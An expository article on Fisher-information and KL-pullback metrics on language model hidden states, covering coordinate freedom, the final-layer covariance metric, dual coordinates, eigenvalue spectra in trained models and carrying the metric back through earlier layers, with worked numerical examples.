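# Fisher-information and KL-pullback metrics on language model hidden states

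## Why distance between hidden states needs a definition

A Fisher-information metric on the hidden states of a language model measures how far apart two nearby hidden states are. A hidden state is the vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that the model holds at one layer and one position in a text. Under this metric, two hidden states are close when they lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next token, however much their numbers differ. Researchers measure the difference between the two predictions with KL divergence and pull that measurement back to the layer they are studying, so the metric is also commonly called a KL-pullback metric. They have used this metric to identify which parts of an input drive a prediction, to steer models by editing hidden states, and to change weights with fewer side effects.

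### From tokens to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running sum at a given position is the residual stream, and its value after a layer is that layer's hidden state, h. Normalising the last layer's output gives the final hidden state, z.

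The model turns z into a prediction with its unembedding matrix, which has one row w_y, the unembedding vector, for every token y in the vocabulary. Multiplying matching coordinates of w_y and z and adding up the products gives the token's logit, w_y · z. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

p(y | z) = exp(w_y · z) / Σ_v exp(w_v · z)

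In a toy model, the hidden state z has two coordinates, and the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). At z = (1, 1), the logits are 1, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. At z = (2, 1), the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

KL divergence measures how far one such distribution p is from another, p′:

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / p′(y) )

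This is the average, over tokens drawn from p, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. In the toy model, it is 0.123 nats from (1, 1) to (2, 1) and 0.120 nats in the other direction.

### One model, two sets of coordinates

The usual distance between two hidden states is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. Angles and cosine similarity are also computed from these coordinates. But the coordinates are partly arbitrary. If we multiply every final hidden state by an invertible matrix A, we can change the unembedding vectors to compensate and leave every logit unchanged. For example, if A sends (x, y) to (4x + y, y), the unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) become (1/4, −1/4),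 (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the logits are still x, y and 0.

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| State P (logits 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | (5, 1) |
| State Q (logits 2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | (9, 1) |
| State R (logits 1, 3, 0) | (1, 3) | (7, 3) |
| Euclidean distance from P to Q | 1 | 4 |
| Euclidean distance from P to R | 2 | 2.83 |
| Angle between the steps P→Q and P→R | 90° | 45° |
| KL divergence from P to Q | 0.123 nats | 0.123 nats |
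| KL divergence from P to R | 0.463 nats | 0.463 nats |

Q is closer to P than R is in the original coordinates, but R is closer in the new ones. We cannot tell the two versions of the model apart from their outputs, so behaviour alone does not determine the Euclidean distances.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied the same procedure to two small trained image classifiers. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the predictions stayed the same on every test image and no logit changed by more than about 0.000015, yet the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the average change was 0.05. In both networks, the mean Jaccard overlap (shared entries divided by all entries on either list) between each image's ten nearest neighbours before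 and after was 0.72. Cain describes this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, but the number replaced on each list is closer to one or two of the ten.

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) states as a proposition that any network that passes through a hidden layer can be rewritten with an invertible map A inserted at that layer and its inverse just after, without changing any output distribution. Euclidean relations between the hidden states are preserved only if A preserves angles on those states. Picozzi also distorted the hidden coordinates of several models. As the distortion grew, three standard measures of similarity between models, computed from hidden states, degraded, while agreement computed from output distributions stayed constant to machine precision.

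Transformers complicate this, because their architecture does not allow every invertible matrix A. RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which is proportional to its Euclidean length. It therefore commutes with rotations and reflections but not with a general invertible matrix. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes the freedom in the residual stream as orthogonal, meaning that only rotations and reflections are allowed. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisation, adds that the same rotation must apply to the embeddings, every layer and the output head, because all layers write into one shared sum. Rotations preserve Euclidean distances and angles, so someone could fairly argue that the architecture makes Euclidean geometry the natural choice, even if the model's behaviour does not.

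This defence fails at the final layer. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* notes that these scales can be folded into the next matrix. Doing so at the last normalisation stretches the coordinates of z by different amounts without changing any logit, so the Euclidean distance between two final hidden states depends on where the scales are stored. The defence is stronger at earlier layers, but it shows only that the distance is well defined for a given architecture. Steps of equal length can still change the output by very different amounts. In the toy model, the step (1, 0) changes the output by 0.123 nats starting from P and by 0.065 nats starting from R.

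The coordinates of hidden states also reflect how the model was trained. Earlier work had found that some individual coordinates of the residual stream have special significance, although theory predicts that none should. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimiser, which normalises its updates coordinate by coordinate. If this is right, the pattern is a poor guide to what the model computes.

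### Movements and measurements

The arbitrariness causes problems when someone wants to change a hidden state on purpose. A small change δ in h is a vector. The gradient q of a score with respect to h, such as the gradient of one token's logit, is a covector, which maps δ to the resulting change in the score, q · δ, to first order. Both are lists of the same length, but they transform differently. Under the map h → Ah, δ becomes Aδ, while q becomes A^-T q (the inverse of A, transposed, times q), which keeps q · δ unchanged. The result of adding a gradient directly to a hidden state therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

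In the toy model's original coordinates, the covector for token a's logit is (1, 0). Adding it to z raises a's logit by 1 and leaves b's unchanged. In the new coordinates, the same covector is (1/4, −1/4). Adding that to the new z is equivalent to a step of (1/8, −1/4) in the old coordinates, which raises a's logit slightly and lowers b's by twice as much. Stepping along the gradient therefore changes the logits differently in the two coordinate systems, even though the model computes the same function in both. For this reason, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call the usual practice of adding a linear probe's weight vector to a hidden state a "type mismatch".

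Converting a covector into a movement requires an inner product, a rule that assigns a number to any pair of movements u and v and so defines lengths and angles. In coordinates, it is u^T M v for some symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues, and the movement corresponding to the covector q is M^-1 q. Euclidean geometry sets M to the identity matrix I, so q and its movement have the same coordinates. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (Ollivier, 2013) explains that the inner product makes steps of the same coordinate size longer in some directions than in others, and that the direction of steepest ascent takes these lengths into account. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most widely used steering methods treat all directions equally, an assumption that is seldom stated.

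A Riemannian metric, usually just called a "metric" in this literature, assigns an inner product to every point of a space, varying smoothly from point to point. A single M might not work for hidden states, because the step (1, 0) has a different length at P than at R.

### Measuring distance in the output

The remedy is to choose M based on the model's behavior. Park and colleagues start from the requirement that two hidden states should count as close when they induce close output distributions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) also criticizes the Euclidean metric for ignoring the output distribution.

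KL divergence yields a metric when expanded to second order. The divergence between the predictions at a hidden state h and at h + δ is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum and the first-order term vanishes. For small δ, the divergence is therefore approximately ½ δ^T G δ, and the matrix G serves as M. KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, but swapping them changes only terms of third order and higher, so G is the same either way.

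At the final layer, this matrix is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the model's current probabilities. Extending it to an earlier layer requires the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to h. A small movement δ at the earlier layer becomes approximately Jδ at the end, and the pullback metric gives δ the length that Jδ has in the output. A movement that doesn't change the prediction has length zero, so G can be a degenerate metric.

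If someone changes coordinates by A, then G becomes A^-T G A^-1 and every length stays the same. As Picozzi notes, any metric transforms this way. Euclidean distances would also stay the same if we replaced the identity with A^-T A^-1, but we would have to choose which coordinates were the original ones, and the model's behaviour doesn't determine which ones those are. The KL metric doesn't require this choice, because anyone can compute it from the outputs in any coordinates.

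### Why this metric on distributions

Chentsov's theorem is the standard justification for using KL divergence rather than, for example, the Euclidean distance between two lists of probabilities. According to the theorem, the Fisher information metric is, up to an overall scale, the only metric on probability distributions that respects statistical sufficiency.

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps all the information about which distribution in a given family produced them. For example, a model might give two possible tokens probability 0.5 each, and a change might move 0.1 of probability from one to the other. Suppose the token that gains is then split into two interchangeable spellings, chosen by a fair coin. The coin flip carries no information about the model, so recording the token without its spelling is a sufficient statistic, and a sensible distance should be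 the same before and after the split. The squared Euclidean length of the change falls from 0.02 to 0.015 when the token is split. The Fisher metric divides each squared change by the token's probability before adding, which gives 0.04 in both cases. Half of that, 0.02, is very nearly the KL divergence between the original and changed distributions, because KL divergence reduces to half the Fisher quadratic form for small changes.

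Picozzi's sketch of the proof starts with the uniform distribution, where the metric must have the Fisher form, up to a constant, because it can't depend on how the outcomes are labeled. Splitting outcomes into equal parts extends the result to every distribution with rational probabilities, and continuity extends it to all others.

Chentsov's original theorem covers finite sets of outcomes, such as a vocabulary. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) restates it in a simpler form due to Amari and Nagaoka. The theorem requires invariance across all models with finitely many outcomes at once, so it doesn't rule out another natural metric on one particular family. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) rules out such alternatives for exponential families, where the log-probability of an outcome is linear in the parameters apart from a normalising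 term. Softmax predictions with fixed unembedding vectors form such a family, with z as the parameter. Dowty assumes only a mild regularity condition and invariance under the family's own sufficient statistics and under repeated independent sampling, and derives the result from the central limit theorem.

The theorem does not determine whether to use the next-token distribution or, say, the distribution over whole continuations. It also treats tokens only as labels, so the Fisher metric does not reflect that "Paris" is more like "Tokyo" than like a comma. Picozzi notes that describing how probability moves between separate sets of tokens requires an additional measure of distance between the tokens.

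### Where the idea came from

C. R. Rao introduced the use of Fisher information as a metric in 1945. In 1998 Shun-ichi Amari used it to build a training method, the natural gradient, which penalises a change in a network's parameters according to the KL divergence it causes instead of its numerical size. Ollivier extended the approach in 2013 to the activities of individual units, working backwards from the output. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks II* (2015) extended it to recurrent networks that predict symbols. Sigmoid and tanh units describe the same networks in different numerical codings, but in a small experiment Ollivier ran on a simple compression task, ordinary gradient descent ended with an average loss of about 36 bits per example in one coding and 25 in the other. In the same computing time, his two most complete coordinate-independent methods reached between 0.3 and 1.5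 bits.

Pullback metrics are much older than neural networks; *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (2018) traces them to Gauss. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) applied them to generative models, whose latent space gives a distorted view of the data they generate. *Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis and co-authors, 2021) used the Fisher metric on the generator's output distribution to measure changes, and got the same matrix form that language-model researchers now use. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) defined the pullback on language-model hidden states. In 2026, Park and colleagues worked out steering at the final layer, Wang and colleagues moved to the intermediate layers where people usually intervene, and Picozzi applied the metric to editing, attribution and fine-tuning as well.

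## The metric at the final layer

Only the unembedding matrix and the softmax come between the final hidden state z and the prediction, so the metric there has an exact formula. It is the covariance matrix H of the unembedding vectors, mentioned earlier, and we derive it by differentiating one function twice.

### Two derivatives of the log-normaliser

That function is the log-normaliser, the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by:

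A(z) = log Σ_v exp(w_v · z)

The log-probability of a token is then log p(y | z) = w_y · z − A(z). The first term is linear in z, so all of the curvature comes from A.

The gradient of A is the derivative of the sum divided by the sum. This weights each unembedding vector by its softmax probability and gives the mean unembedding vector, w̄:

∇A(z) = Σ_v p(v | z) w_v = w̄

The gradient of log p(y | z) is therefore w_y − w̄, the difference between the token's vector and the average one. A small step in this direction raises the token's log-probability.

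Differentiating again requires the gradient of each probability, which is p(v | z)(w_v − w̄). The result is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under p:

H = ∇²A(z) = Σ_v p(v | z) (w_v − w̄)(w_v − w̄)^T

To connect H with KL divergence, take two states z and z′ and substitute their log-probabilities into the definition. The terms w_y · z and w_y · z′ average to w̄ · z and w̄ · z′, which leaves

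KL(p_z ‖ p_z′) = A(z′) − A(z) − w̄ · (z′ − z)

Park and colleagues identify the right-hand side as the Bregman divergence of A, which is the height of A at z′ above its tangent plane at z. Since A is convex, this height is never negative. In the earlier toy model, A rises by 0.546 from P = (1, 1) to Q = (2, 1), while the tangent plane at P rises by 0.422, the probability of token a. The difference is the 0.123 nats in the table.

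For a small step δ, the Taylor expansion of A(z + δ) starts with A(z) + w̄ · δ + ½ δ^T H δ. The first two terms cancel in the Bregman formula, so the KL divergence is approximately ½ δ^T H δ.

Statisticians define Fisher information differently, as the average outer product of the gradient of log p(y | z) with itself. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* starts from that definition and arrives at the same matrix, W^T (diag(p) − p p^T) W, where W is the unembedding matrix and p is the vector of probabilities. The middle factor, diag(p) − p p^T, is the Fisher metric on the logits. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) derives its entries, which are p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere.

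A step δ changes the logit of token y by w_y · δ, and δ^T H δ is the variance of these changes under the current probabilities. If a step raises every logit equally, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same, because softmax cancels a shared shift. The variance is large when the logits of likely tokens change by very different amounts.

### A three-token example

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "east", "west" and "north", with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 2). The first coordinate of z determines the relative probability of "east" and "west", and the second raises or lowers the logit of "north".

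| | z = (0, −0.752) | z = (2, −0.752) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "east" | 0.45 | 0.954 |
| Probability of "west" | 0.45 | 0.017 |
| Probability of "north" | 0.10 | 0.029 |
| Mean unembedding vector | (0, 0.20) | (0.936, 0.057) |
| H, first diagonal entry | 0.90 | 0.095 |
| H, second diagonal entry | 0.36 | 0.111 |
| H, off-diagonal entry | 0 | −0.054 |

At the first state, the predicted KL divergence for a step of 0.1 along the first axis is ½ × 0.90 × 0.1² = 0.0045 nats, and the exact value is also 0.0045. Along the second axis, the predicted value is 0.0018 and the exact value is 0.0019.

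At the second state, the first axis is about ten times cheaper than before and the second about three times cheaper. The order of the two axes has also reversed. To see why, rewrite the covariance as a sum over pairs of tokens:

H = Σ_{i<j} p_i p_j (w_i − w_j)(w_i − w_j)^T

Each pair of tokens contributes to the metric along the difference between its two vectors, in proportion to the product of its probabilities. At the first state, the pair "east" and "west" contributes 0.81 of the metric's value of 0.90 on the first axis. At the second state, "east" has nearly all the probability, and the same pair contributes only 0.067. The contribution from "east" and "north" changes much less, because the product of their probabilities falls only from 0.045 to 0.027. This pair now accounts for nearly all of the metric's value on the second axis.

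The off-diagonal entry also comes from this pair. At the second state, δ^T H δ is about 0.10 for the step (1, 1) and 0.31 for the step (1, −1), although both steps have the same Euclidean length. The first step raises the logits of "east" and "north", while the second raises the logit of "east" and lowers that of "north", which separates the two most likely tokens.

No fixed change of coordinates can make distances Euclidean at both states, because a change that turned the first matrix into the identity would turn the second into a different matrix.

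### Dual coordinates

The mean unembedding vector w̄ can also identify the prediction. Park and colleagues call it the dual coordinates of the state. If A is strictly convex, each attainable w̄ corresponds to exactly one z, so either vector identifies the output distribution. The z for a given w̄ is the one that maximises z · w̄ − A(z).

H relates small steps in the two sets of coordinates, since a step δ in z moves w̄ by about Hδ. The KL divergence is therefore about half the inner product of these two steps. In the example, moving the first state by (0.1, 0) moves w̄ by (0.09, 0), and half of 0.1 × 0.09 is again 0.0045 nats.

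The hidden state can in principle take any value, but w̄ always lies inside the convex hull of the unembedding vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all, because it is an average of those vectors with positive weights. In the example, the hull is the triangle with corners at (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 2). Moving z from (0, −0.752) to (2, −0.752) takes the first dual coordinate from 0 to 0.936, which brings w̄ close to the corner for "east". Moving z by another two units, to (4, −0.752), adds only 0.059. w̄ changes more slowly near the boundary because H, its derivative with respect to z, shrinks there.

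Because the relation between z and w̄ is nonlinear, the midpoint between two states depends on whether it is taken in z or in the dual coordinates w̄. For example, "north" has a probability of 0.029 at both the state (2, −0.752) and its mirror image (−2, −0.752), which strongly favours "west". At the midpoint in z, (0, −0.752), the probability of "north" is 0.10. At the midpoint in w̄, it stays at 0.029, and "east" and "west" split the rest equally.

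Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained models. When they interpolated in z between a context that predicts "Paris" and one that predicts "Berlin", continuations that suited both contexts, such as "the" and "called", gained probability near the midpoint, while "Paris" and "Berlin" lost it. In a model that matches images with captions, a picture of a black-and-white dog was much more probable at the midpoint in z between "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either end. Interpolation in dual coordinates kept probability on the options from both ends.

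They explain this by the asymmetry of KL divergence. The midpoint in z minimises the average divergence from the new prediction to the two old ones, which heavily penalises giving probability to a token that is unlikely at either endpoint. The dual midpoint minimises the average divergence in the other direction, which penalises giving little probability to a token that is likely at either endpoint.

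Park and colleagues describe the dual path as a linear mixture of the two distributions. This description is exact in the three-token example, where every mixture corresponds to some z. A real vocabulary has many more tokens than z has coordinates, so usually no hidden state produces the mixture. The dual midpoint is then the prediction with the same mean unembedding vector as the mixture, but its individual probabilities can differ. Their steering method, dual steering, is based on moving in the dual coordinates.

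### Two tokens, near-certainty and rank

With only two possible tokens, of probability p and 1 − p, the sum over pairs has a single term:

H = p(1 − p)(w_1 − w_2)(w_1 − w_2)^T

Only the part of a step along w_1 − w_2 contributes to its length under the metric. The squared length is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the same step has a squared length about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at even odds.

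Predictions in a real model can come close to this case. Park and colleagues give the example of a state that assigns probability only to words such as "father" and "uncle". The covariance then describes variation among those words and has almost no component along the direction from "father" to "mother". H therefore contains hardly any information about the direction needed to change the text from male to female words.

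When one token has nearly all of the probability, every product p_i p_j with i ≠ j is small and H is close to zero. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026), a paper on pre-training dynamics, bounds how fast this happens. The largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − p p^T is at most 1 − Σ_y p(y)², which is at most 2(1 − p_max), where p_max is the probability of the most likely token. Multiplying by the square of W's largest singular value gives a bound on H.

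*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* gives a bound of ½ on the same eigenvalue for any prediction. The first bound is tighter once p_max exceeds 0.75, and at p_max = 0.999 it is 0.002, 250 times smaller than ½. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* also shows that the total probability of all other tokens is at most (V − 1)e^(−g), where V is the vocabulary size and g is the gap between the two highest logits, so the upper bound on H falls exponentially as the gap grows.

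The ½ bound limits the curvature of A everywhere, so the KL divergence caused by a step of any size is at most a quarter of the step's squared Euclidean length times the square of W's largest singular value. A step with a small enough Euclidean length is therefore guaranteed to cause only a small KL divergence.

The rank of H is the number of independent directions in which moving z changes the next-token distribution. It is at most the smaller of d, the number of coordinates of z, and V − 1, where V is the vocabulary size. The one is subtracted because raising all the logits equally has no effect on the distribution. In current models V is far larger than d, and *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* points out that the bound then allows H to have full rank.

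The exact rank of H doesn't depend on the hidden state. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a direction has zero length under H only if it changes the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary by the same amount, and that depends on W alone. When researchers call H low-rank at a particular state, they mean that most of its eigenvalues are negligible or lost to rounding. The inverse of H may therefore exist mathematically but be useless in practice.

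Adding the same vector c to every unembedding vector does not change the model's output probabilities. Every logit changes by the same amount, c · z, which softmax cancels. The mean w̄ also shifts by c, so the deviations w_v − w̄ and the matrix H stay the same. The dual coordinates shift by c, so only differences between them are meaningful.

Cosine similarity between unembedding vectors lacks this invariance. Adding (2, 0) to the three vectors in the example gives "east" (3, 0) and "west" (1, 0). These two vectors pointed in opposite directions before the shift and point in the same direction after it, although all predictions stay the same.

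### The spectrum of H in trained models

The eigenvalues of H, listed from largest to smallest, form its spectrum. A step of length 1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of about λ/2 nats, if the quadratic approximation holds that far. Wang and colleagues argue that a few eigenvalues must make up most of the spectrum's total, because a model usually puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Picozzi found that the five largest eigenvalues made up 55% of the total on natural text across six models.

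Picozzi found that, between ranks 2 and 80, the eigenvalues fall roughly as one over rank, in models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and across several families and vocabularies. A calculation on nine models gave a noticeably steeper decline, with a median exponent of 1.155. At that exponent, the eigenvalue falls about 70-fold from rank 2 to rank 80, compared with 40-fold for an exponent of 1.

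The pattern holds only up to a crossover, which Picozzi detected in every combination of model and context. Beyond it, the eigenvalues fall faster, with a median exponent of 1.73. Under a standard criterion for comparing statistical models, a single power law was the better choice in fewer than 7% of cases.

Most of these spectra also come from a truncated vocabulary. Picozzi kept the 512 most likely tokens in each context and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. These tokens covered 90% of the probability on average and did not reach the intended 99% in any context. The truncation could have distorted the result, but a calculation with the full vocabulary reproduced the fit for ranks 2 to 80.

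The one-over-rank pattern probably comes from language itself. When we sort the tokens by their probability in a given context, the probabilities also fall off roughly as a power of rank. Picozzi connects the two through the contribution of each token to the covariance:

q_y = p(y | z) ‖w_y − w̄‖²

These contributions always add up to the sum of the eigenvalues. If the vectors w_y − w̄ were all perpendicular, each token would have its own eigenvector, and its contribution would be the corresponding eigenvalue. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the vectors for the most likely tokens could be nearly perpendicular.

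In the three-token example, the tokens' contributions do not match the eigenvalues. At the first state, the contributions are 0.468, 0.468 and 0.324, while the eigenvalues are 0.90 and 0.36. Both sets sum to 1.26, but "east" and "west" lie almost on one line through the mean, so their contributions fall mostly along the same eigenvector.

Trained models fall in between. Picozzi proves upper and lower bounds on each eigenvalue in terms of the sorted contributions, but the bounds are loose in practice because many likely tokens have similar unembedding vectors. The main constant in the upper bound would be 1 if the vectors were perpendicular, but its median over 56 spectra was 14. The eigenvalues still followed the contributions much more closely than the bounds guarantee. Over ranks 8 to 64, the median ratio of eigenvalue to contribution was 0.87.

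Picozzi then tested whether the contributions could predict the eigenvalues. He fixed the method using two model families, Pythia and GPT-2, then applied it to nine models from five other families, with 64 new contexts for each model. These included Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers but also end in a softmax over unembedding vectors. The prediction had no fitted parameters, and he computed the true eigenvalues only to score it.

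| Family | Models | Typical error in an eigenvalue, ranks 8–32 | Error in the exponent | Error in effective rank, as a share of full rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2 | factor of 1.15 | 0.086 | 0.027 |
| GPT-Neo | 2 | factor of 1.19 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Mamba | 2 | factor of 1.22 | 0.073 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2 | 2 | factor of 1.23 | 0.078 | 0.036 |
| RWKV | 1 | factor of 1.21 | 0.076 | 0.052 |

The effective rank here is a soft count of the eigenvalues λ above a threshold α, equal to the sum of λ/(λ + α) over all the eigenvalues. Eigenvalues far above α each add almost 1 to the count, and those far below add almost 0. Picozzi averaged the error over ten values of α.

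The prediction's errors in the eigenvalues were 5 to 9 times smaller than those of a flat spectrum with the same total, and 14 to 26 times smaller than those of the same contributions in shuffled order. Both baselines are weak, since a plain one-over-rank curve would also fit better than a flat spectrum. The differences between contexts are better evidence, because no single fixed curve could predict them. Across all 576 combinations of model and context, the predicted and measured exponents had a correlation of 0.97.

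Picozzi tested 14 models from seven families, comparing the full contributions, which use both probabilities and unembedding vectors, with a version that used only the probabilities. In all seven families, the probabilities alone predicted the effective rank better, but the full contributions predicted the exponent better. The number of directions that matter therefore seems to depend mostly on how concentrated the prediction is, while the rate at which their importance declines also depends on where the unembedding vectors lie.

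The probabilities also contribute more to the steeper tail than the unembedding vectors do. When Picozzi replaced the real unembedding vectors with random ones but kept the real probabilities, the spectrum still steepened beyond the crossover, by 0.47 in the exponent. The steepening disappeared when the vectors were random and the probabilities followed an exact power law. The real unembedding vectors added a further 0.27.

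All these eigenvalues depend on the coordinates of z, because they measure the metric relative to Euclidean length. Picozzi notes that the exponent is therefore not a property of the metric alone, although it is stable across the models he tested. For the prediction test he used standardised coordinates, in which the vocabulary's mean-centred unembedding vectors have equal variance in every direction. This allows different models to be compared on the same basis, although other coordinates could have been chosen.

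## Carrying the metric back to earlier layers

People usually edit hidden states in the middle of the network, several layers before the prediction. The final-layer matrix H measures how much a step in z changes the prediction, so we also need to know how a step in the earlier hidden state h moves z. The Jacobian J of z with respect to h gives this to first order.

### The chain rule

Let f be the function that the remaining layers compute, so that z = f(h), with the hidden states at earlier positions held fixed. A small step δ changes z by

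f(h + δ) − f(h) = Jδ + terms of second order in δ

Substituting this change into the final-layer formula gives

KL(p_h ‖ p_{h+δ}) ≈ ½ (Jδ)^T H (Jδ) = ½ δ^T G δ, with G = J^T H J

The curvature of f affects the KL divergence only from third order on, because it adds a second-order term to the change in z, and the quadratic form multiplies that term by a factor that is at least first-order.

Suppose the three-token model with "east", "west" and "north" has one more layer before z, and that layer adds (h₂, −h₂/2) to its input (h₁, h₂). Then z = (h₁ + h₂, h₂/2), and J has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.5). At h = (1.504, −1.504), z is again (0, −0.752), where H is diagonal with entries 0.90 and 0.36. G then has the rows (0.90, 0.90) and (0.90, 0.99).

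| Step in h | Resulting step in z | Predicted KL (nats) | Exact KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.05) | 0.0185 | 0.0182 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | (0, −0.05) | 0.00045 | 0.00044 |

The two steps have the same Euclidean length, but the first changes the prediction about 41 times as much. If taken directly in z, they would have had equal predicted effects. The difference comes from the extra layer, which adds the two coordinates together, so they cancel in the second step.

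With many layers, J is a product of one Jacobian per layer. If J_ℓ is the matrix of derivatives of layer ℓ + 1's hidden state with respect to layer ℓ's, then

G^(ℓ) = J_ℓ^T G^(ℓ+1) J_ℓ

and the recursion starts from H at the final hidden state. Pehle and Slotine (2026), in *Riemannian Optimization in Modular Systems*, use the same rule to pass a metric back through networks built from modules. A linear layer with matrix M turns G into M^T G M. For an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately, J_ℓ is a diagonal matrix of slopes, so a coordinate on a flat stretch of the function gets almost no length.

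### The curvature of the loss

G also appears in optimisation. The training loss for a next token y is −log p(y | z). All of its curvature in z comes from the log-normaliser, so its matrix of second derivatives (its Hessian) with respect to z is H for every y. With respect to h, the Hessian has two parts:

J^T H J + Σ_k (w̄ − w_y)_k ∇²f_k

Here f_k is the k-th coordinate of f. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian in optimisation, keeps the first part and drops the second. Wang and colleagues point out that the resulting matrix equals G, whichever token comes next.

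The dropped part depends on y and can have negative eigenvalues, whereas G never does. If we average over tokens drawn from the model's prediction at h, w_y averages to w̄ and the dropped part vanishes, so G is the exact Hessian of the expected loss on those tokens. On real text, G and the Hessian can differ because the next token comes from the text.

### Invariant lengths, changing matrices

Suppose we replace h with h′ = Ah and insert A^-1 just before the next layer. The remaining layers now compute f(A^-1 h′), so their Jacobian is JA^-1. z is the same as before, and so is H. The new metric is

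G′ = (JA^-1)^T H (JA^-1) = A^-T G A^-1

A step δ becomes δ′ = Aδ, and its squared length is

δ′^T G′ δ′ = δ^T A^T A^-T G A^-1 A δ = δ^T G δ

The length of the step is therefore invariant, as are the angles between steps, the rank of G, and the step that raises a score most for a given KL divergence. The entries of G depend on the coordinates, and so do its eigenvalues, its eigenvectors, and anything else computed from the eigenvalues alone, except the rank.

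In the example, G has eigenvalues of 1.85 and 0.044, so its condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, is 42. If we choose A to be the square root of G, G′ is the identity and its condition number is 1. The step that produced a KL divergence of 0.0185 nats still does.

The eigenvalues of the metric G depend on the coordinates used for the hidden states, so *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* recommends comparing spectra between layers or checkpoints in whitened coordinates, where the hidden states have equal variance in every direction, or using summaries that depend less on the coordinates. The problem is milder for a transformer's residual stream, because the rotations and reflections allowed there don't change the eigenvalues of G.

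### Damping depends on the coordinates

Turning a concept covector q into a movement requires G^-1. When some eigenvalues of G are tiny, the inverse produces enormous steps along the matching directions, so researchers add a small positive matrix before inverting, usually αI. This damping breaks the invariance. In the new coordinates the damped direction is

(A^-T G A^-1 + αI)^-1 A^-T q = A (G + αA^T A)^-1 q

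In the old coordinates, this is (G + αA^T A)^-1 q. The damping term is now αA^T A instead of αI, and the two give the same result for every q only if A is a rotation or a reflection.

Take a G with 0.90 and 0.36 on its diagonal, q = (1, 1) and α = 0.36, and stretch the first coordinate tenfold.

| | Original coordinates | First coordinate stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal of G | 0.90, 0.36 | 0.009, 0.36 |
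| q | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Undamped direction, in original coordinates | (1.11, 2.78) | (1.11, 2.78) |
| Damped direction, in original coordinates | (0.79, 1.39) | (0.03, 1.39) |

The undamped directions agree. With damping, the stretched version almost stops moving along the first coordinate.

Picozzi damps with αR, where R is a second metric that must transform as G does, from R to A^-T R A^-1, so that the extra factors cancel. He tested this numerically on a family of random coordinate changes. Transforming R along with G recovered the original direction to within 10^-12, while resetting R to the identity in the new coordinates changed the direction by an amount of order one.

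Transforming R makes the calculation consistent but doesn't determine which R to start with. Picozzi uses the identity in the model's own coordinates. This choice can matter a good deal, because R determines the step in directions where the eigenvalue of G relative to R is well below α, while G determines it where the eigenvalue is well above α. Picozzi typically sets α to 1% of the largest eigenvalue, so R dominates in every direction whose eigenvalue is far below that.

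Even uniform rescaling changes the effect of a fixed α. Multiplying h by t divides G by t², so α becomes t² times larger relative to G. Wang and colleagues avoid this by setting α to the median positive eigenvalue of G, which shrinks by the same factor. Their rule corrects for uniform rescaling but not for stretching a single coordinate.

### Directions with little or no length

A step v has zero length under G when Jv has zero length under H. This can happen because a layer on the way to z discards v, or because the resulting change at z shifts every logit equally. Wang and colleagues prove that v has zero length at layer ℓ exactly when J_ℓ v has zero length at layer ℓ + 1. If J_ℓ is invertible, both layers have the same number of independent zero-length directions.

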